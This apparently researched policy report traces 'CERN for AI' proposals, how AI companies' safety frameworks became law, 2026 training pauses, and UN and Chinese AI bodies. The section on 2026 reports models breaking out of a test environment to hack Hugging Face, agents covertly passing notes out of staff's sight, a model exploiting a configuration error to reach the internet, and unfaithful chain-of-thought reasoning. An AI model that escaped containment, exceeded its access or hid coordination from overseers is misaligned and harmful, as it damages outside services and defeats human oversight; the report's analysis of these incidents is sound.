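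Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the label "CERN for AI" covers very different designs. He compares AI development to a world where each building is put up by one person without enough time or expertise, because the law forbids builders to work together or because they distrust each other's countries. He would like countries and companies to pool their efforts, though he is not sure this is the right plan overall. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some would compete with commercial laboratories, some would test other people's models and some would mainly supply Europe with computing power.

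These differences affect whether a hub would make AI safer. Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, complains that it is often unclear whether a proposal is meant to promote safety or capabilities. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, focuses on neither and treats a European CERN for AI as a decision about who owns and governs the continent's infrastructure. A government can support the label without accepting any one of these purposes, so the phrase is much more useful in speeches than in deciding what to fund.

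### A detailed design

Juijn and his co-authors wrote the most detailed plan in 2024 for the International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. The think tank considered earlier proposals too modest. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* objects that they were mainly about using AI in science, and calls for an institute that can build world-leading models. The plan would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, and the central estimate breaks down as follows.

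| Item | Main assumption | Cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia "superchips" at €65,000, each containing two AI chips | 13 |
| Connections between chips | A markup on the price of the chips | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
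| Other running costs | Maintenance and administration | 1 |
| **Total** | | **31.5** |

The electricity price looks low for Europe, but it has little effect on the total cost, which depends mostly on chips and the equipment around them. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 470 megawatts for three years comes to about €0.9 billion, less than the €1.5 billion in the budget. At three times that price, it would come to €2.6 billion, which would add only about €1 billion to the total.

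The hub would cost about €10.5 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN's members contribute, but large technology companies spend far more. The hub's three-year total is about $36 billion, whereas Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. At that rate, it would spend the hub's entire three-year budget in about ten weeks. These companies use much of their equipment to serve customers, which a hub would not need to do on the same scale, so the gap in research spending is smaller than the gap in total spending.

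An AI hub's equipment would also become outdated sooner than CERN's. CERN's first large accelerator started up in 1959 and still feeds particles into the Large Hadron Collider. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so members would have to keep paying for new ones just to keep up. A hub would therefore need long-term funding even more than CERN does, and would find it harder to get.

Juijn and colleagues accept that Europe would be outspent if it competed on the methods companies already use. They want the hub to change how AI is developed by running three to ten research programmes on neglected ideas for trustworthy AI. One might try to build systems with a mathematical proof that they stay within set limits, and another might study what happens inside a model. If the research failed, the hub could rent its computers to companies and universities.

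All the researchers would work in one city, because experienced people are scarce and learn from one another. The computers could be elsewhere, on up to five sites with available land and reliable electricity. Chips constantly exchange data during a large training run, so spreading them across many countries would slow the work too much. Each member state will still want a share of the construction. According to the plan, compromising on such demands caused earlier failures, such as a scheme in which 16 countries shared less than €100 million to train models in their own languages.

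Security would have two tiers. Most research would be open, with enough protection to stop amateurs and opportunists. The upper tier would hold dangerous models, reports on threats and some defensive work, including intelligence gathering. Its protection follows a scale from the American think tank RAND that ranks attackers roughly by how much money they have. Level 3 is meant to stop an operation costing about $1 million, level 4 one costing $10 million, and level 5 one costing $1 billion. The upper tier would start at level 3, with staff checks at level 4, and might move to level 5 later.

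That level of protection seems too low for a project of this size. Governments able to mount the most expensive operations would be interested in the hub from the start if its research were good. But stronger protection would mean fewer visitors and publications, the main ways CERN's work benefited its members. A hub that helped gather intelligence would be closer to the laboratory Amaldi refused to join than to the one he wanted in Europe.

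*Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' second report, from early 2025, describes how the hub would be governed. Programme directors could fund outside researchers or use teams of their own. Member countries would have final control. One expert board would check that the work served the mission, and another would advise on developing and releasing models. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join. The hub would be a joint undertaking, a kind of public-private body that the European Union can set up under its existing treaties. This would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, but it would tie the hub more closely to the EU's budget, which its members renegotiate every seven years.

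### What Europe has by December 2026

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". In February 2025 von der Leyen declared that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission later compared some of its programmes to CERN. Hoos and Irgens think none of these programmes closely resembles it. They list six features behind CERN's success: a treaty between governments, independence from companies and from any one institution, scientists as well as officials on the governing council, stable long-term funding, a single site, and visiting researchers who take what they learn back home. They also insist that all funding be public. Even the Centre for Future Generations' design falls short of these criteria, since it relies on a joint undertaking and private money.

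| | Money | Computing power | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | €107 million to start | Access to machines elsewhere | A website, working groups and a register of good practice |
| AI gigafactories | €10 billion public and €20 billion private, mostly not yet committed | At least 700,000 chips planned | Bidding opened in July 2026 |
| European Future AI Initiative | More than €1 billion | 100 million chip-hours a year, reportedly | Due to start in spring 2027 |
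| ICAIN | Mainly contributions in kind | Time on existing supercomputers | Pilot projects |

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a European Commission programme that helps scientists use AI. Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports a starting budget of €107 million and more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The larger figure seems to be the Commission's target for all AI research in its main science fund, so RAISE will probably have much less. Companies and foundations can also donate computing time, software, data or access to models, and Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

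RAISE's register includes a service that lets researchers analyse images with AI models without powerful computers of their own. Chiang Jurado (2026), in *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy*, adds that RAISE is still concentrating on finding out what scientists need. This work is useful, but it aims to spread existing AI through science and has little bearing on how anyone builds the most advanced models.

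The gigafactories are very large data centres. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the EU is offering €10 billion for seven of them and hopes for another €20 billion from investors. Each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of the EU's present AI centres. Stan (2026) cautions in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips are American.

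If all seven gigafactories open, they will together have more chips than the 400,000 in Juijn and colleagues' design, for about the same amount of money. Each would be slightly larger than one of the hub's five campuses. Europe could then have the computing power of a CERN for AI without the laboratory. Hoos and Irgens are right that the gigafactories differ from a CERN for AI, because companies will build them and they come with no common research programme. But the missing research programme would be comparatively cheap, since staff and running costs other than electricity make up only €5.5 billion of the hub's €31.5 billion cost.

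The seven governments that met in Paris in December may have begun to create a shared AI research hub. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that their non-profit laboratory will combine public computing time with €800 million promised by private partners over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and says the laboratory will work on frontier models from the second quarter of 2027.

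It will do so with very modest means. If the €1 billion has to last five years, that is about €200 million a year, or 2 percent of the annual budget in the 2024 design. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news story, gives the computing power as 100 million chip-hours a year. This equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than 3 percent of what Juijn and colleagues wanted. The same summary says the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, which is sensible given that it can't compete on size. The initiative is more like CERN than the earlier programmes are, since several governments are pooling resources for open research, but private partners are supplying most of the money.

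Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) instead lends computing time and expertise to researchers who lack them, especially in poorer countries. The Swiss government and the country's two federal institutes of technology announced it at Davos in January 2024, with partners that include a Finnish supercomputing centre and the African network Data Science Africa. Like Intelsat, it could affect who benefits from a technology, though its scale is tiny so far.

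### What a hub could change

A hub might influence AI through safety research, public models, the people it trains or the standards it sets. The argument for safety research is that companies copy one another and avoid ideas that may fail. Dafoe estimates that safety researchers only hastened reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies needed anyway. Work on a method that no company wants could have a larger effect, because nobody else would be about to invent it, but companies might not use a method they don't want. They would adopt a published method that made their products more reliable, which could make AI safer but also speed up the race. If a method made models slower or more expensive, governments would probably have to require it.

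A central laboratory may also be the wrong way to organise such research. *Building big science from the bottom up* argues that safety research is more likely to keep its purpose if it grows out of many smaller groups. CERN needed a single site because physicists had to share one enormous machine. Some AI research, such as studying the largest models, also needs a large shared machine, but much of it needs only a fraction of the 200,000 superchips and can be done in several places at once.

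The two Swiss institutes and their national supercomputing centre already released a public language model, Apertus, in 2025. It was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and they published full details of its data and training. Companies in China and elsewhere also give away strong models, though they usually keep the training data private. A hub would therefore add less than the Human Genome Project did, because the alternative to that project was Celera's restricted database. The hub's models would be most valuable to scientists who want to trace a model's behaviour back to its training. Juijn and colleagues warn that an inferior model will get little use, but they would keep the hub's most capable models private if these became dangerous. The hub would then be withholding the models that people most want it to share.

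CERN's visitors return to their universities and teach others, but AI researchers have more tempting places to go. Juijn and colleagues cite figures showing that 71 percent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13 percent leave for the United States, and some companies offer their best recruits millions of dollars in shares. The budget of €500,000 per employee is generous for a public institute, but it would not match those offers. Some people would stay for the freedom to publish, as some physicists did, while others would learn to run large training projects at public expense and then join a company. Even so, governments badly need people with this experience to write rules and inspect laboratories, and few other places outside industry can train them.

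Shared standards would cost the least. RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes a RAISE working group that hopes to establish common principles for trustworthy AI in research. An early standard can last, as the Web's did, but Web developers adopted CERN's software because it was free and helped them reach more readers. A demanding safety test takes a company time and may reveal faults in its product. Such a test would spread easily only if customers or regulators insisted on it, and a hub cannot make them do so.

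### Whether inspection should come first

Some campaigners for AI treaties think a hub is a distraction because, in their view, the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research. They see a different problem with each of three versions of the idea. Merging the leading companies into one project and pausing everything else could make AI much safer, but the companies would never agree. A new European laboratory is politically possible but would stay two or three generations behind, so it would not influence the systems that matter. A centre for safety research could do good work, but companies could ignore it.

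The campaigners would begin with an agreement on red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and then create an agency like the IAEA to verify compliance. Leaders of AI companies have supported such an agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for both an equivalent of the IAEA and a CERN-like project on AGI safety, so not everyone sees the two as alternatives.

History only partly supports this order. The Montreal Protocol began with modest limits that its members later tightened. But the IAEA is eleven years older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its inspectors already had some experience when the treaty greatly expanded their work. An agency can come first if governments agree on a useful task for it before they agree on prohibitions.

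Inspectors also need reliable tests. They can't enforce a red line against AI that can help make a biological weapon unless they can test for that ability, even in a model that behaves differently when tested. The consultants of 1946 wanted their atomic authority to do its own research for a similar reason. The need for testing is a good argument for a public laboratory, but the laboratory could be fairly small. Juijn and colleagues would give this work to a single unit within their hub, modelled partly on Britain's AI Safety Institute, which operated without hundreds of thousands of chips.

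Supporters of a hub can add that it draws on different funding and politicians than the campaign for red lines does. Finance ministers who would never pay for a treaty organisation may pay for European competitiveness, so cancelling the hub would not necessarily help the campaign. Supporters also argue that Europe will have more influence over AI if it can build some. But Europe already has influence through the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, and a laboratory with 2 percent of the proposed budget will add little to it.

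A hub that caught up with the American companies by using their methods could also be dangerous. In Bostrom's model of a race, the leader can do less safety work without losing its lead when its closest rival is nearer, and the hub would be another close rival. A hub that stayed far behind would not change this pressure. This favours a hub that works on different methods and publishes them over one that tries to build the most capable model.

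*IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes both a monitoring agency and a shared research hub. The agency would monitor computing power, and only countries that accepted its rules could import large numbers of chips. The largest training runs would all take place at the hub, which would share its models under the agency's supervision. Companies could no longer ignore the hub, but it would be a monopoly like MacAskill's, and it would be just as hard to persuade the companies and the great powers to join.

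A binding limit might also prompt much of the research that a hub is supposed to do, just as the Montreal Protocol prompted research into CFC substitutes without a shared laboratory. But CFCs are easy to measure, and nobody has yet worked out how to measure most of what the proposed AI limits would restrict. A public laboratory could start working on those measurements now, before governments agree on where to set the limits.

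## How AI companies' safety frameworks spread into law

AI companies began to write down limits on their own models before any government required them to. In September 2023 Anthropic, an American AI company, promised to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to stop training them if its safeguards didn't keep up. Other companies soon made similar promises. By January 2026 California required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union had a code of practice that called for one. The practice resembles the norms Finnemore and Sikkink studied, except that it spread among companies before it reached governments. The promise to stop training weakened as the practice spread, even though the duty to have a framework became stronger.

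### What Anthropic promised in 2023

When Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, were already developing the general idea behind it. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

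At each level, Anthropic needed one set of safeguards, mostly security against theft, before it trained a model and a second set before it released one. If tests during a training run showed level 3 abilities while the company's security was still at level 2, Anthropic would have to pause the run until its security reached level 3. This applied even if it never meant to sell the model, because a thief could still misuse it.

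Under the policy, Anthropic compared the danger of its models with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' models out of the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which one company's recklessness would excuse another's. But it also said the policy would change over time, and set out a formal process for revising it.

### From one company to sixteen

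The British government took up the idea before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic welcomed this support in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI told the summit that it was preparing one, and published its Preparedness Framework that December. The framework kept the main elements of Anthropic's policy: a list of dangerous abilities, graded levels, a level at which the company would not release a model, and a higher one at which it would stop developing it. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

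Days later, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries, including Zhipu in China and Naver in South Korea, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025, stating which risks it would find intolerable. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments therefore extended Anthropic's promise to stop training to sixteen companies, but without Anthropic's detail, since each company could choose its own thresholds. The signatories were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but the commitments had no inspectors or penalties.

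OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress three days before the Paris summit began, and Meta published its first framework the same week. Several other signatories missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI released only a draft, which applied to future models, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date too and published the final version in August. No one has pointed to any customers or contracts it lost as a result. Even so, most leading American developers had published a framework by the spring of 2025, up from one company eighteen months earlier.

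### What the laws took over

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework, define levels of risk by what a model can do, and continue to develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

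California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill close to California's law.

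| | Who decides how much risk is too much | Must the company stop training at that point? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Yes | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | Yes | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Each company, supervised by the European Commission | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
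| California, 2026 | Each company | Only if its own framework requires it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Each company | Only if its own framework requires it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California made it illegal for a company to ignore its own safety framework, but lets the company decide what the framework contains. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating a single incident at OpenAI at $4 million to $15 million, several times the maximum fine for one violation.

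In some ways the laws went further than the companies' voluntary policies, none of which carried a fine. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The $1 billion threshold is about a hundredth of the financial damage that Anthropic had in mind in 2023.

Companies have since copied the law's wording into their own documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework California requires and the public summary of the one the EU code requires. It credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, but its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California's law, as does its description of an AI out of control. That description includes behaviour that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

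This document is weaker than the Seoul commitments on the central point, because it contains no plain promise to stop training a model whose remaining risks are too high. OpenAI promises only not to deploy such a model. It adds that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development", which implies that one with unacceptable risks might not be. OpenAI's strongest promise is in its separate Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law, so the company can more easily argue that the framework is voluntary.

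### Whether Europe's rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad because the EU's market is so large. A company that wants European customers must obey European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Other governments may then copy the rules, often with the support of companies that already comply. Bradford thinks the effect depends on a product being hard to split into separate versions for different markets. A rule about training should therefore spread more easily than one about release, because a company trains a large model once for the whole world but can easily switch off a feature in one country.

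OpenAI's framework offers some evidence that regulation can in turn change companies' frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger in its Preparedness Framework. The EU code, published three months later, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, a risk the Californian law does not mention. OpenAI's combined document now lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The effect is shallow, though, because OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release is probably better than testing it beforehand.

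European rules have also given companies an argument to use elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers that had signed the EU code as complying with state requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed the code. If the same document satisfies several governments, each similar new law costs companies less to comply with than the last, which gives them a reason to oppose different laws. These increasing returns may explain why New York moved towards California's text.

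However, influence has mostly run in the opposite direction from the one Bradford describes. American companies had adopted the central idea nearly two years before the EU published its code. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required written safety protocols, so the state did not need a European example. Meta refused to sign the code but stayed in the European market. In 2024, it had withheld some models from Europe instead of changing them for everyone, citing unpredictable European regulation. Europe seems to have added a category of risk and larger fines to an American idea. The Commission could not enforce these rules against the companies until August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the fines will change how anyone trains a model.

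### The promise to stop

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for help with biological weapons. This is good evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, since without it there would have been no level 3 to prepare for. But the safeguards were ready in time, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic would have stopped without them.

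OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it updated its policy and dropped its promise to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the update the policy's most significant yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports that outside experts review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

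The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many of its earlier commitments. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and had not been at Anthropic when it made the promises, thinks it was a mistake to rely on specific commitments and prefers ambitious goals. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls that Anthropic's employees had never described the old policy as conditional on what other companies did. The policy's 2023 text supports this. Anthropic had kept the right to revise the policy, so the change broke no rule, but it gave up the promise because of what other companies did, which it had once refused to accept as an excuse.

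A promise to stop is most useful when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is also when the company is most tempted to revise the promise. Anthropic started the norm that a developer must stop, then abandoned it. It still felt obliged to explain its decision at length, much as the United States did when it kept its land mines in South Korea. The norm that a developer must publish its reasoning was still strong.

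### What the companies did in 2026

An incident in July 2026 soon tested how much the written promises mattered. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer, but continued smaller runs and work on products.

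Forlini reports a second cause. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. In either case, this is the closest anyone has come to showing the norm at work, because a company named a danger in advance, found signs of it in a model before release, and stopped part of its training. The hack makes the cause uncertain, since OpenAI might have paused after such an embarrassment even without a framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack.

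The safeguards also add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the training they cover. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an automated alert is false, they must pause the run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) traces the error to the system that looks up internet addresses. During this pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that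 the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as that delay, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would restore the link between safety and training that is missing from the document OpenAI wrote for California. But OpenAI proposed it after three months of incidents, and a framework is meant to settle such things beforehand.

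A framework can also describe a safeguard that works less well than readers assume. According to Forlini, the agents behind the July hack had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without OpenAI's staff knowing. Inspectors in the 1980s were similarly unaware of Iraq's undeclared plants. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". It has since expanded this monitoring, including its checks on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

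### What a six-week delay is worth

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay at his own company. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

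Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, reached a very different figure. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

During the delay, Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with help from existing AI models, so the January run will start from better methods than the November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 6 percent faster, for example, the loss is 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

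The same forecasters expect a greater effect from a waiting period, during which a company may train a new model but not yet use it to develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping this up while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the waiting period because the wait applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic postponed pretraining once. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic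 is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff.

These estimates depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, which nobody has been able to test. They also measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal even if it does not change that timing. Judging the delay by its stated purpose requires knowing what improved, which Anthropic's risk reports may eventually show.

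The delay also complicates the history of the norm. Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and before any incident forced it to stop. So whether a company stops depends on its leaders, who can pause without a written rule or revise the rule when they do not want to stop.

### Two readings of the same history

On a favourable reading, voluntary policies gave legislators a text they could use. In 2023 few officials knew how to regulate a model whose abilities its own makers could not predict. The frameworks offered a method of testing for particular abilities and tying safeguards to the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how companies spread such practices among themselves in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down,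 and he writes that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei stands to benefit from this account, but it is consistent with the spread of frameworks from one developer to most of the leading ones in eighteen months.

The other reading is that the companies wrote the standard they were willing to meet. Both American laws mainly require a company to follow the framework it wrote itself. The parts that would have restricted companies most, a halt to training and New York's proposed ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, did not make it into the final laws. A company that knows a court may hold it to its framework also has a reason to promise less.

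The wording of the laws supports both readings, so it helps to consider what would have happened without the early policies. Europe would probably have regulated AI anyway, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Anthropic's policy. Legislators might have turned to licensing or legal liability for harm instead. In the United States, where industry has defeated stricter bills, they might have passed nothing. The early policies therefore probably affected the form of the laws more than whether they passed. They made frameworks written by the companies themselves the usual instrument, and legislators who build on those frameworks will find it hard to take the choice of thresholds away from the companies.

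Some AI companies now want government rules that could slow or stop AI development. Amodei proposes that frontier developers should have to be tested by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and that the government should be able to block training runs as well as releases. He would also require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic said it dropped its own promise to stop because competitors might continue, and Amodei's proposal would solve that problem among American companies by requiring them all to stop. OpenAI plans to develop standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", and wants compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

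Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks a national law can't provide enough time to make superintelligent AI safe. He believes this would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. If he is right, an American law would face the same problem as Anthropic's original promise, but with a foreign competitor instead of a domestic one.

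## The United Nations talks and China's AI organisation

Limiting both American and Chinese developers would require an agreement between governments. By December 2026 governments had three new bodies where they might work towards one: a scientific panel and a forum at the United Nations, and an organisation that China founded in Shanghai. That autumn Singapore raised the idea of a UN treaty on AI, the UN's secretary-general asked for a global framework within a year, and a UN committee split over a text that places no restrictions on anyone.

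### A panel to advise and a forum to talk

In September 2024, UN members decided to create the panel and the forum as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. They settled the details the following August in a General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

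The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not for their governments. They review existing research on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, much as the UN's climate panel reviews climate science. They brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a UN transcript. Their reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing any, and cover only civilian AI. Many of the international talks on military AI are still exploratory, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict.

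The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. AP (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that China wanted the panel to make "capacity-building" a core issue, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI.

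The panel published a brief on that subject on 22 November. It found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommended that countries test models in their own languages. Such work is useful because companies may neglect it, and a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language the developer never tested.

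The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every UN member on formally equal terms, and companies, researchers and campaigners can also take part. It met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, said later that 111 of the countries there had never joined any discussion on AI. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the resulting 18-page summary by the co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, in which protecting children was a recurring theme. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on the most important issues.

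According to the same article, the forum's main difficulty is that including everyone, which gives it legitimacy, also makes substantial agreement harder. This difficulty is unusually severe for frontier AI because only a few countries have companies that build the most capable models. A statement that all 193 members can accept is likely to require little of those countries.

### The organisation in Shanghai

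China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states. A Chinese state television report, 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), lists eight more signatories at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and was still preparing the organisation to start work.

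Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He did not treat WAICO as a rival to the UN's own bodies. WAICO's stated aims include more international cooperation, safe and ethical AI, and wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These aims have more to do with sharing AI than with restricting it.

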